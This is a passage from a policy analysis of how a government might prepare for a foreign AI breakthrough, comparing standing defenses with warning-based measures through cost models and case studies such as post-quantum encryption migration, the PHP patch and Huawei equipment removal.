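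The record since 2024 is mixed. President Trump revoked the order that contained the reporting rules in January 2025. METR's work inside Anthropic resembled the inspections that Wasil and colleagues wanted, but it depended on the company's consent. A House committee advanced Obernolte's bill in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). In October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). It could grow into the preparedness office that Wasil and colleagues wanted, but *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that it has no statutory authority for now.

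Another proposal would help more directly against a foreign attack. IFP describes a planned information-sharing center for AI threats. Banks, utilities and other infrastructure companies would report AI-enabled attacks to the center, which would alert the others so they could fix the same flaw. The alerts would come too late for the first victim but might protect later targets, even if nobody knew who was behind the attack.

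These arrangements cost much less than hardening. Keeping one seat filled for all 168 hours of the week takes just over four people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. At IFP's figure of $350,000 per person, that is about $1.8 million a year. Staff on call at home cost less, and drills mostly use the time of existing staff.

### China's version

China's government has put emergency response into the same policies that promote AI. Its 2025 AI+ initiative sets goals for spreading AI broadly through the economy, and Jackson notes that it also calls for AI risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The country's 15th Five-Year Plan discusses a system for managing AI risks from development to use.

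China keeps a registry of public-facing AI products, so officials know which company to call when one goes wrong. But the registry would not help with an American breakthrough, and in that case Beijing would have the same problem as Washington. It is also unclear from the policies how many people are on duty or whether anyone has practiced.

American planners could still copy the timing by requiring an agency to write its emergency plan before it puts AI into a power grid or a benefits office. The agency would then at least have a plan when the AI failed. Some of that work would also help against a foreign attack, since staff would have to know how to run the system without AI.

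### The case for preparing without a forecast

Several RAND researchers argue for measures that would be useful however AI develops. Chorev and Predd want leaders to prepare now for hard trade-offs, whether they are bullish or bearish about AI, because some steps that seem unnecessary today will look obvious in hindsight. That is probably true, but it is a poor guide to spending because many other steps will still seem unnecessary in hindsight. It better supports making plans, which cost little to write or discard.

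Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a more specific proposal in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They worry that countries will race toward AGI because they expect the winner to gain a lasting and overwhelming advantage. They propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled military forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes.

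The Cold War inspired this strategy. A nuclear force that can survive a first strike does not have to fire at the first sign of an attack, so a false alarm is less dangerous. Likewise, a country that could absorb the effects of a rival's AI breakthrough would have less need to know exactly when it happened. But it would still need intelligence. Backup power for data centers is useful against any attack, whereas a defense against a rival's AI-guided drones requires some idea of what the drones can do. Funding for military defenses would therefore have to come with funding for intelligence collection.

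Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, considers resilience across society the most important part of the plan he proposes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. As with nuclear weapons, an attacker should expect that the victim will still be able to retaliate. Under the plan, the United States would also improve its intelligence and invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and it and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Mazarr opposes "mutual assured AI malfunction," or MAIM, in which states would sabotage any rival that seemed about to gain a monopoly on superintelligence. He argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

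Mazarr expects intelligence about AI to become more important than reporting on foreign militaries. His plan depends on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country complete dominance. If progress instead comes in a sudden jump, promises of restraint will be less reliable, because a country close to a decisive lead will have a reason to break them. Resilience will also matter more, because nobody will have time to build it afterward. A planner who doubts the forecast can therefore still follow his advice on spending.

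Jackson argues that a country's economic gain from AI is what remains after the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that gets advanced AI later but handles it better could gain more than the leader. In his illustration, the latecomer's costs are 5 percent lower than the leader's.

How much resilience helps a latecomer catch up depends on the size of AI's costs. Suppose AI brings each country $100 billion a year in benefits, the leader pays $90 billion a year in costs, and the latecomer starts five years behind but pays 5% less. The leader nets $10 billion a year and the latecomer $14.5 billion, so the latecomer catches up about 16 years after the leader began. If the leader's costs are only $20 billion, catching up takes 405 years. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less when AI does little damage. Resilience is therefore a way to win a race only if AI does great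 damage, but it is sensible insurance against that possibility.

He also points out that most resilience measures, unlike sanctions or retaliation, don't require a government to know who caused an incident, which can take a long time to establish. A power company can switch to manual controls while investigators are still working out whether a foreign army, a criminal or the company's own software was responsible.

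### Measures worth buying even if nothing happens

A defense is a no-regret measure if it would save more than it costs by protecting against criminals, accidents, storms and ordinary disease, without counting any protection against a foreign AI breakthrough. Jackson gives the example of biosecurity, which would help against natural disease even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon. He adds that many steps taken after September 11 proved useful against dangers unrelated to terrorism.

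Even if it had no foreign AI models to worry about, the government would almost certainly want hospital software repaired promptly, but it probably wouldn't want a stockpile of drugs against one imagined microbe. It would still want the testing center for American models, though it might want a smaller one.

Planners should treat the label with some suspicion, because everyone with a favorite project would like to use it. If a measure really pays for itself, a planner should ask why nobody has bought it already. Sometimes there is a good reason, such as when a company would pay for better security but its customers would get most of the benefit. Sometimes the savings have been overestimated. Even a measure that deserves the label can be a worse use of the next million dollars than another that deserves it.

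### Objections to general defenses

General defenses may miss the threat that arrives, because a rival can plan around them. Their supporters can reply that attacks take many forms, but the worst damage tends to fall on the same few systems, such as power, communications and hospitals. Military planners reason similarly in capability-based planning, which prepares for a range of tasks instead of one named enemy. The argument is stronger for recovery than for prevention, because a filter built to catch known hacking methods may miss a new one, while an offline backup will usually restore the files whichever method was used.

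Spending on defense also has no natural limit, because a country can always add another backup. Estimates for the testing center alone start at $26 million, and IFP calculates that matching Britain's effort as a share of government spending would take $850 million. Jackson's idea of net benefit implies stopping when the next dollar of resilience would save less than a dollar of damage, but nobody can locate that point exactly. IFP offers a workable substitute. It estimated costs from the jobs that the government had assigned to the center, so Congress can at least see what each job costs and refuse to fund some of them.

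A list does not entirely solve the problem. IFP says that research on hidden backdoors in AI models could absorb many more people before returns diminish. Intelligence agencies also seldom say they have enough information, so this is hardly a reason to prefer collection.

The success of standing defenses is also hard to measure. A year without a disaster may mean that the defenses worked or that nobody attacked, whereas intelligence collection produces reports that someone can check later. The drills that Wasil and colleagues recommend partly address this problem. A planner can use them to measure how long a warning takes to reach the right official, or how long a power company needs to get its control room running again, and compare those times from year to year.

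However, the drill has to be a fair test. Scale withheld its DualChem questions from AI developers because models learn to do well on tests that circulate widely. Staff who know the date and script of an exercise have a similar advantage, so the most useful figures would come from a drill that nobody on duty expected.

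## Comparing the warning likely to arrive with the time defenses need

A government can leave a defense until a warning comes only if it would then have time to decide on the defense and finish it. A surge measure is therefore worth planning only if

warning interval ≥ decision time + building time.

Building time runs from approval until the protection works, and includes hiring, buying, installing and testing. The warning interval starts when officials have good enough evidence to act on, which may be long after the first rumor.

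Suppose a state needs two months to approve backup systems for its hospitals and six to install them. It needs eight months' warning. If it can expect only five, faster approval won't solve the problem, because installation alone takes six. The state has to install the systems now or do enough in advance, such as signing contracts and training staff, to finish the rest within five months.

The test is too strict for defenses that help even when only partly finished. If a warning gives hospitals time to repair only half their computers, those repairs are still worth making. A planner can't know the warning interval in advance, so they should run the test with a short interval as well as a likely one.

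### Encryption takes years to replace

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of them. Governments and companies are therefore moving to post-quantum encryption, which relies on different problems that should be too hard for quantum computers as well. The move is slow because encryption is built into browsers, bank cards, satellites and a lot of old equipment whose owners may not know what encryption it uses.

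An adversary can also record an encrypted message today and read it years later. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*. Michele Mosca, a cryptographer at the University of Waterloo in Canada, wrote a simple inequality to show what this means for timing. Let x be the number of years that secrets must last, y the years that the migration will take, and z the years until somebody can break the present encryption. There is a problem if

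x + y > z.

Suppose messages must stay secret for 10 years, migrating to new encryption takes 7 years, and an adversary will be able to break the old encryption in 12 years. The last message sent with the old encryption, at the end of year 7, must stay secret until year 17, but the adversary can read it from year 12, which is 5 years too early. Any message sent with the old encryption after year 2 can also be read before its 10 years are up, so the migration would have to finish within two years to protect every message.

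The result depends heavily on the kind of secret and the date of the attack. For the same 7-year migration:

| How long the secret must last | Attack possible in 12 years | Attack possible in 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| No time at all, like a login code | 5 years to spare | 2 years short |
| 5 years | Just in time | 7 years short |
| 10 years | 5 years short | 12 years short |
| 25 years | 20 years short | 27 years short |

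Whether a 12-year warning is long enough for a 7-year migration also depends on how long the data must stay secret. The warning leaves time to spare for login codes, but for a diplomatic cable that must stay secret for 25 years, the migration should have finished 13 years ago.

In 2024 the White House estimated that moving federal civilian systems to post-quantum encryption would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. That is roughly $700 million a year, about the size of the one-year cut proposed for CISA. The estimate excludes national security systems, which hold many of the secrets that must be protected longest.

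The date of the attack can also move suddenly, even without a quantum computer. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that the internet relies on. The weaknesses were there from the start. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the US government's post-quantum standards are unaffected. The companies did not name the algorithms or say when they found the weaknesses, so outsiders cannot work out a new value for z.

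The companies did shorten their own y. They had planned to finish moving their systems several years from now, and now aim for the first half of 2027, with critical systems finished earlier. If they meet that date, much of the time in their old plan was a matter of priority. That is encouraging, but software companies with thousands of engineers can change their own systems more easily than a government can change the radio in an old aircraft.

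Three days earlier, the NSA had told the owners of national security systems to speed up their own migration. The first of its six steps is an inventory of the cryptography in use, according to the R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026). An agency can take this inventory without waiting for a warning or a new algorithm. Until it does, it cannot estimate how long its migration will take, so it cannot apply the test.

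Delay can also lengthen the job. DiMolfetta reports an NSA warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, so owners would have to replace it. From January 1, 2027, NSA rules generally require new equipment for national security systems to support the newer algorithms. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, argues that readiness now depends more on agility, the ability to change algorithms quickly, than on faith in any one algorithm.

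Public evidence for that view appeared in July, when researchers using an Anthropic model significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and found a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that neither result affected systems in use, but anyone who read it had four months' notice that AI was becoming good at this work. A government can finish an inventory in four months, but replacing its encryption takes far longer, so the replacement has to be a standing defense.

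### The PHP flaws, where a repair took ten weeks

Software repairs are much faster. Some 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif reported a flaw that let an attacker take over a PHP server without a password. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day. PHP's developers released the repair 71 days later, on October 21.

Those 71 days were nearly too many. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attack to October 17, four days before the public repair, so the defense was late by the strict test. It still prevented a great deal of harm, because the developers had arranged for the largest web hosts to get the repair early and in secret. Word leaked on October 20, and the developers brought the public release forward. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security,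 but the pain isn't over*, had expected an initial wave of mass break-ins, but none came. Whittaker attributes this partly to luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit.

A system stays vulnerable until a released repair is installed. Browsers usually update themselves, but many PHP servers need an administrator to install the repair, and some run versions too old to get it. On October 27, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) reported the first confirmed successful attacks. *PHP2Shell flaw exploited in chained attacks targeting unpatched Check Point gateways* (Jones, 2026) reported that by mid-November hackers were using the flaw against these gateways, which guard the entrance to a company's network, and in some cases then erasing data. For the owners of those gateways, the building time had not ended nearly four weeks after the repair came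 out.

Some defenders gained time more crudely, by taking their websites offline. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that companies and governments did this to hundreds of sites on the day of the release. Switching off a website takes minutes and needs hardly any warning, but few hospitals or banks could stay offline for long.

The quick repair also depended on people hired before the emergency. The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, had created a security team in May and added a specialist in July. The foundation says that without its funding, several people could not have worked on the flaw full time, and eventually around the clock. A planner who lists software repair as a surge measure should therefore count the repairers' pay as a standing cost.

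Even this case involved a slow decision. A developer had noticed the first signs of the problem in 2024, at least nineteen months before Calif's report. The team considered several repairs, but each risked breaking other software or creating a new weakness. The team worked by consensus and could not agree, and nobody had yet shown that an attacker could use the flaw. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both the decision process and a lack of resources. The response took ten weeks from the working attack, but about two years from the first sign of the problem.

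### Huawei equipment and a decision that took eight years

Huawei is a purer case of slow decision-making. The House intelligence committee published its warning about Huawei and ZTE equipment in October 2012. Congress barred federal agencies from buying the equipment in 2018 and in 2020 ordered small carriers to remove it. Congress provided $1.9 billion for the removal in December 2020, but the carriers needed about $3 billion more, which it did not provide until December 2024.

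The law gave each carrier a year to finish after its first payment, with extensions if needed. So the building time was a year or two, while the decision took about eight years, or twelve including the time spent finding the money. More intelligence would not have helped much, because the warning was already public and came more than early enough.

Congress had reasons to hesitate. Nobody had shown the public an attack through a rural carrier's equipment, and removing the equipment would have cost money in 2012 too. But carriers kept installing it, so each year of delay added to the equipment that taxpayers later paid to remove. The House Homeland Security Committee sees the same pattern in drones from the Chinese company DJI. By the time the government restricted new foreign models in December 2025, police departments and power companies across the country were already using DJI's drones.

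The committee fears a repeat with Chinese AI models, which could be harder to remove than a radio on a tower. A company can download a model, rename it and build it into other products. Those products are hard to trace, and replacing the model in them can take months.

### How much warning American models give

For AI, the most useful warning may come from a country's own laboratories. If American companies build a model that can break into well-defended networks, American officials can test it and assume that Chinese developers will have something similar before long. This avoids much of the difficulty of observing foreign programs. The lag between the two countries is then roughly the amount of warning American officials have.

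Recent measurements put the lag at between three and seven months:

- Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks. It was the best model whose weights anyone could download.
- Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), found a longer gap in the ability that worries defenders most.
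- The House committee relays an American developer's finding that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete software attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, five months after Anthropic had judged that model too dangerous for general release.

The cyber figures are the better guide to hacking, though a cautious planner would also check whether a defense could be ready in three months. All the figures concern models that people outside the company can test, and a rival may be able to use a model before then. Suppose that public releases are six months apart, that American officials see their own country's model one month before its release, and that a Chinese developer has its model for two months before posting it. The warning interval is 6 + 1 − 2, or five months. If officials first see the American model a month after its release, the interval drops to three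 months. CISA first saw Mythos at least that late.

Early access to domestic models is therefore a cheap way to get more warning. It requires an agreement with the company and costs a few testers' salaries. An extra month of warning helps a hospital as much when it comes from this access as when it comes from a spy in Beijing.

The December cryptography findings suggest how tight the timing could be. If a Chinese laboratory were three to seven months behind and looked for the same weaknesses, it would find them between March and July 2027, counting from the announcement. It could find them sooner, because the American companies made their discoveries before announcing them. The companies' own deadline of mid-2027 falls within that period, though they have not said that is why they chose it. The federal migration runs to 2035.

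### When the preview fails

American models give the best preview of a foreign developer's models when that developer copies them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using thousands of accounts to hold millions of conversations with its Claude models and training their own models on the answers. This kind of copying requires the American model to exist first. But a developer that finds its own new method could overtake American models in some skill without any such preview.

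The three-to-seven-month range is also weak evidence about a secret military program, because it comes from tests of released models. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, told Axios that the Chinese may well have very good models they have not released, and that Americans are arrogant to assume otherwise. He offered no evidence of such a model, but those tests cannot rule one out.

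A rival could eliminate the lag by stealing the weights of an unreleased American model. It would then have the same capability that day, possibly before American officials had finished testing the model. Better security at American laboratories therefore lengthens the warning interval as well as protecting the companies' property.

The preview can also fail at home if companies stop showing what their best models can do. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and the company shut off access for everyone. Axios suggests that other American developers may now hesitate to show their strongest models for fear of similar treatment. If the government punishes a company for revealing a dangerous ability, it will probably learn about the next one later. It may still need to restrict such a model, but it should arrange confidential testing first.

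Even a perfect preview from the home laboratories shows only that an ability is possible and roughly when others may have it. It cannot show whether a rival intends to use the ability or against whom, which matters little for general defenses but a great deal for military countermeasures.

### Years or months

Some researchers think all these intervals are too short, because it takes time to gain power from an invention. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people and institutions adopt even very capable AI slowly. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, and saw large gains only after redesigning whole factories around them. The CNAS view that AGI would not automatically bring dominance rests on similar reasoning.

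On this view, a planner could add years to the warning interval for a weapon such as a better drone, and satellites could observe some of the production. The United States could start many of its countermeasures after the first signs and finish them in time.

The Five Eyes cybersecurity chiefs warned in June 2026 that the timeline was months, but they meant cyberattacks, a different kind of harm. A hacker does not have to redesign a factory, and a program that breaks into one hospital can try thousands of others the same night. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that two months later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Several signatories sell the models or the protection, so their letter is weaker evidence than it looks.

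Events since then mostly support the shorter estimate for hacking. In late September and early October, about three months after the Five Eyes statement, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The House committee cites public reports that the attacker used a publicly available Chinese hacking tool containing a DeepSeek model. The attack shows how little time passes between a usable model and a serious break-in, even without a secret breakthrough. The PHP episode points somewhat the other way, since the worst predictions for October did not come true.

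The two views are compatible if the planner estimates a separate warning interval for each kind of threat. For hacking, three to seven months is a reasonable estimate, though less is possible. For new weapons or a shift in economic strength, the warning is longer because years of production and training follow that initial lag. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a good reason to wait before buying some military countermeasures, but not to put off fixing a water company's software.

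The warning time for biological weapons is harder to estimate. A model could give someone a dangerous design in an afternoon, but that person would still need a laboratory, materials and skill. Making the weapon could take weeks or years, depending on who is doing it, and planners should not count on it taking years. A small laboratory is also much harder to detect than a drone factory.

### How beliefs about time change the decision

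Three to seven months is less time than the normal American budget process takes. The President usually sends Congress a request in February for the fiscal year that starts in October, so the money arrives at least eight months after the request. A defense that has to wait for this money fails the test for hacking even if it takes no time to build.

Congress can move much faster when it is frightened. The response to Huawei took eight years, but in 2020 the White House asked for emergency COVID-19 money on February 24, and the President signed a larger sum into law eleven days later, on March 6. How quickly officials decide therefore depends largely on how much time they think they have, and they may be wrong.

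*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes Two Moonshots, an exercise in which RAND watched people make this judgment. RAND ran it six times, with participants playing senior officials advising the President. They first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a program to build AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company had passed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI, and that it wanted direct government support.

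The first report gave participants a warning interval of up to 12 months, but that was Beijing's goal, and a program can miss its goal by years or fail. Participants had to judge whether the schedule was technically believable, and later whether the American company's claim was true. Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on what they understood AGI to be.

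The participants all had the same intelligence report but favored different responses. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that could help American developers but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were more willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

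Six runs of a game cannot show what a real President would do, and participants risk nothing by recommending bold action. Still, the exercise shows a danger in cutting decision time whenever a warning arrives. The procedures that slow a decision also give someone a chance to notice that the 12-month schedule is a boast, and officials who believe they have no time to check are the most likely to act on a mistake.

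Participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether a rival's AGI would bring a durable advantage. A permanent expert body should do this, because a government that started hiring experts after the first intelligence report would use up much of the 12 months before it had an answer.

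## Calculating which is cheaper

Weather forecasters have an old rule for deciding when protection is worth its price. Suppose an orchard owner can protect the trees for a night for $1,000, and an unprotected freeze would ruin $10,000 of fruit. Protection pays when the chance of a freeze is above 10%, because $1,000 is 10% of $10,000. In symbols, the owner should protect when

C / L < p,

where C is the cost of protection, L is the loss it would avoid and p is the probability of a freeze.

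*The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) analyzes a case with these proportions and one freeze every 30 days on average. Over 30 days, an owner who never protects the trees loses $10,000 on average, while one who protects them every night spends $30,000. Perfect forecasts would reduce the average total to $1,000. The imperfect forecasts in Stephenson's example reduce it only to about $8,100 at best, when they catch just under half of all freezes and raise false alarms on about 8% of other nights.

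A government that fears a foreign AI breakthrough can likewise accept the risk, defend itself all the time, or pay for forecasts and act after a warning. The calculation must also include the cost of the forecasts and the damage that would occur despite any defense.

### The cost of each option

The expected cost per year is:

- Doing nothing: pL
- Standing defense: S + p(1 − s)L
- Relying on warning: K + [ph + (1 − p)f]R + p(1 − hr)L

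| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance in any one year that the breakthrough happens and does serious harm | Varies |
| L | Loss if the government has done nothing | $400 billion |
| S | Yearly cost of standing defenses | $6 billion |
| s | Share of the loss that standing defenses prevent | 0.6 |
| K | Yearly cost of collection and analysis | $1 billion |
| h | Hit rate, the share of real threats with a usable warning in time | 0.5 |
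| f | Chance of a false alarm in a year without a real threat | 0.1 |
| R | Cost of one surge of emergency measures | $8 billion |
| r | Share of the loss that a surge prevents after a timely warning | 0.7 |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. For scale, $1 billion is about 1.2% of the budget request for the National Intelligence Program, and $6 billion is more than eight times the cut proposed for CISA.

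With standing defenses, the government pays S every year, and an attack still does 40% of the damage, or $160 billion. With warning, it pays K every year and R only when it launches a surge. The square brackets contain the chance of a surge in a given year. If p is 3%, that chance is 1.5% for real threats plus 9.7% for false alarms, or 11.2%, so the government would launch a surge about once every nine years. The last part of the formula is the damage that remains. Half of all threats arrive with a warning, and a surge then prevents 70% of the loss, so on average the strategy prevents 35% and leaves 65%.

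In the example, a surge prevents more than standing defenses do because the government can aim it at an identified threat. But if a defense takes longer to build than the warning interval, its hit rate is zero, no matter how good the intelligence is.

At p = 3%, the costs in billions of dollars are:

- Doing nothing: 0.03 × 400 = 12.0
- Standing defense: 6 + 0.03 × 0.4 × 400 = 10.8
- Relying on warning: 1 + 0.112 × 8 + 0.03 × 0.65 × 400 = 9.7

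Warning is cheapest at 3%, but not at every probability:

| Chance per year | Chance within ten years | Doing nothing | Standing defense | Relying on warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | **4.0** | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| 3% | 26% | 12.0 | 10.8 | **9.7** |
| 5% | 40% | 20.0 | **14.0** | 15.0 |
| 10% | 65% | 40.0 | **22.0** | 28.1 |

To find where the answer changes, put the example's values into the formulas. Doing nothing costs 400p, standing defense costs 6 + 160p, and warning costs 1.8 + 263.2p. Warning costs the same as doing nothing when

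400p = 1.8 + 263.2p, so p = 1.8 / 136.8, or about 1.3%.

It costs the same as standing defense when

1.8 + 263.2p = 6 + 160p, so p = 4.2 / 103.2, or about 4.1%.

Warning is therefore cheapest when the annual probability of the threat is between about 1.3% and 4.1%. Standing defenses are justified above that range, and no spending is justified below it.

The band also depends on the other numbers. If the loss were $800 billion, the band would run from about 0.7% to 2.1%, so an error in L matters about as much as an error in p. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* applies a similar model to cities and likewise finds that the value of a forecast depends heavily on the assumed losses and costs of prevention.

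### What a better warning is worth

Information has value in this calculation only if it can lead to a cheaper decision. CAWCR, an Australian weather research center, measures a forecast against the cheaper of two simple policies, always acting and never acting. Applying the same comparison here at p = 3%, the cheapest choice without intelligence is standing defense, at $10.8 billion. Relying on warning would cost $8.7 billion if collection were free, so the information is worth $2.1 billion a year. The government pays $1 billion for it, for a net saving of $1.1 billion.

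At 1%, the same information is worth only about $570 million, less than it costs. At 5%, it is worth about $40 million. Its value peaks at 2.5%, where standing defense and doing nothing both cost $10 billion, because intelligence is worth most when it could change a close decision.

Collection also has to work often enough. At p = 5%, the cost of relying on warning is 21.76 − 13.6h. To match the $14 billion cost of standing defense, h must be 7.76 / 13.6, or about 57%. The required hit rate is lowest in the middle of the range:

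| Chance per year | Cheapest alternative to warning | Hit rate that warning needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Doing nothing | 66% |
| 2% | Doing nothing | 33% |
| 3% | Standing defense | 36% |
| 5% | Standing defense | 57% |
| 10% | Standing defense | 73% |

There have been too few foreign AI breakthroughs to calculate a hit rate. A planner can still ask intelligence officials whether they would expect to catch three out of four, which is roughly the rate warning would need at p = 10% to be the cheaper option. If they hesitate, the planner has some reason to doubt that warning is cheaper.

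The formulas also give a rough guide to spending the next million dollars. At p = 3%, raising the hit rate by one percentage point saves a government that relies on warning about $82 million a year. A ten-person analysis desk costs at most $2.5 million a year, so it would pay for itself by raising the hit rate by 0.03 points, though almost any spending looks like a bargain when the possible loss is $400 billion. For a government that relies on standing defenses, preventing one more percentage point of the loss is worth $120 million a year. The next million should go wherever it reduces the expected loss most, but nobody has good evidence of how much a million would improve either the hit rate or the share of the loss prevented.

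Officials must also act on the warnings they receive. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* sets the threshold for acting at the cost of protection divided by the loss. Here, a surge costs $8 billion and prevents $280 billion of damage, so officials should act if the chance of a real threat is above 2.9%. After a warning in the 3% case, that chance is about 13%, so they should launch the surge even though the alarm is probably false.

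Officials may refuse to act on a warning. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add a compliance rate to the weather model, the probability that people act on a warning. If officials here act on a share q of warnings, the cost of warning at p = 3% is about 13 − 3.3q, and standing defense is cheaper when q is below two-thirds. Congress took about six years to act at all on the 2012 warning about Huawei equipment, so a planner should not assume that q is 1.

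### Where the probability comes from

Britain publishes much of its method for estimating the likelihood of national threats. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), officials judge whether an attacker intends to strike, whether it has the capability, and how vulnerable the target is, then combine these judgments into one percentage. A planner could estimate p for a foreign AI breakthrough in the same way, using intelligence on intent and capability.

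The percentage covers a fixed period. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) uses a period of two years for malicious risks, because they change quickly, and five years for accidents and natural hazards. It sorts each risk into one of five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%.

Those bands are too wide for this decision. A 3% yearly chance is about 6% over two years, which falls in the 5–25% band. But that band covers yearly chances from about 2.5% to 13%, so it includes some values where warning is cheapest and others where standing defense is. The next band down, 1–5%, includes some values where the government should do nothing and others where it should rely on warning. The bands may be good enough for comparing the register's 95 risks, but a planner choosing between these options needs the underlying estimate.

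Two years is also a short time for judging slow defenses. If new encryption takes seven years to install, the planner needs to know how likely an attack is in year eight and later. Hilton, a risk researcher at Cambridge, told a House of Lords committee in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that the assessment had moved from a five-year to a two-year view in 2019. He objected that the shorter view left out dangers that were unlikely at first but more likely later, including those from new technologies. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, later welcomed the return to five years for non-malicious risks, but the period for malicious risks is still two years.

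Hilton also reported that the 2019 assessment left out scenarios less likely than once in 100,000 years. In the running example, that cutoff would do no harm, since a $400 billion loss at those odds costs $4 million a year on average. But it is hard to decide whether a new kind of threat falls above or below the cutoff. Hilton objected that officials had to exclude risks based on very speculative estimates. Britain had prepared mainly for influenza. Its public register listed a toll of up to 100 deaths for other emerging diseases, but COVID-19 killed more than a thousand times that number.

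Britain classes AI itself as a chronic risk, like climate change, and assesses chronic risks by a separate method instead of this scoring. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by pointing to the chronic classification. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out that July, and its guide still treats AI as chronic, though it adds that AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. A planner who wants a probability for a sudden foreign breakthrough will therefore have to estimate it themselves.

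### Choosing without a probability

Suppose the planner can say only that p is somewhere between 1% and 5%. One way to choose is *minimax regret*. Regret is how much more an option costs than the best option would have cost, given the true value of p. The planner finds the largest regret each option could cause, then picks the option for which that figure is smallest. In this example, each option's regret is always largest at one end of the range, so only the ends need checking. The figures are in billions of dollars a year:

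| Option | Regret at 1% | Regret at 5% | Regret at 10% | Worst if p is 1–5% | Worst if p is 1–10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Standing defense | 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 | **3.6** |
| Relying on warning | 0.4 | 1.0 | 6.1 | **1.0** | 6.1 |

If p lies between 1% and 5%, the planner should rely on warning, which costs at most about $1 billion more than the best choice. If the top of the range is above about 7.6%, for example 10%, the planner should choose standing defense.

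So the decision can depend on whether one person in the meeting persuades the others that 10% is possible. The bottom of the range matters too. If p could be anywhere from zero to 10%, the worst regrets are nearly equal, at $6.0 billion for standing defense and $6.1 billion for warning. A planner using minimax regret doesn't have to choose a single probability but still has to choose the limits of the range, and people who want a particular answer can argue for limits that produce it.

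A planner willing to weigh the possibilities can average them. Each option's expected cost rises in a straight line with p, so only the average probability matters. If nine experts say 2% and one says 25%, the average is 4.3%, just enough to make standing defense cheapest. Without the 25% estimate, warning is cheapest. This gives one person a lot of influence, but ignoring a well-informed expert because the others disagree would be worse. The planner should find out what that expert knows.

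*Robust decision making* goes further by testing each option against many possible futures, to find an option that does reasonably well in most of them and to learn when it does badly. With the other numbers unchanged, combining four values of p (1%, 3%, 5% and 10%), three hit rates (30%, 50% and 70%), and two values for the share of damage that standing defenses prevent (0.4 and 0.6) gives 24 futures.

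Warning is the cheapest option, or within $1 billion of the cheapest, in 20 of the 24 cases. The same is true of standing defense in eight cases and of doing nothing in seven. Warning costs over $1 billion more than the cheapest option only when p is at least 5% and the hit rate is 50% or less. In the worst case, it costs $11.6 billion a year more than standing defense.

The score of 20 out of 24 doesn't mean much, because half the futures have p at 3% or below, and a more pessimistic planner would have chosen different ones. The pattern of failures is more useful, because it shows that the planner should worry about a threat that is both fairly likely and hard to see coming, and should switch to standing defenses if evidence builds up that the threat is both.

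### Planning around capabilities

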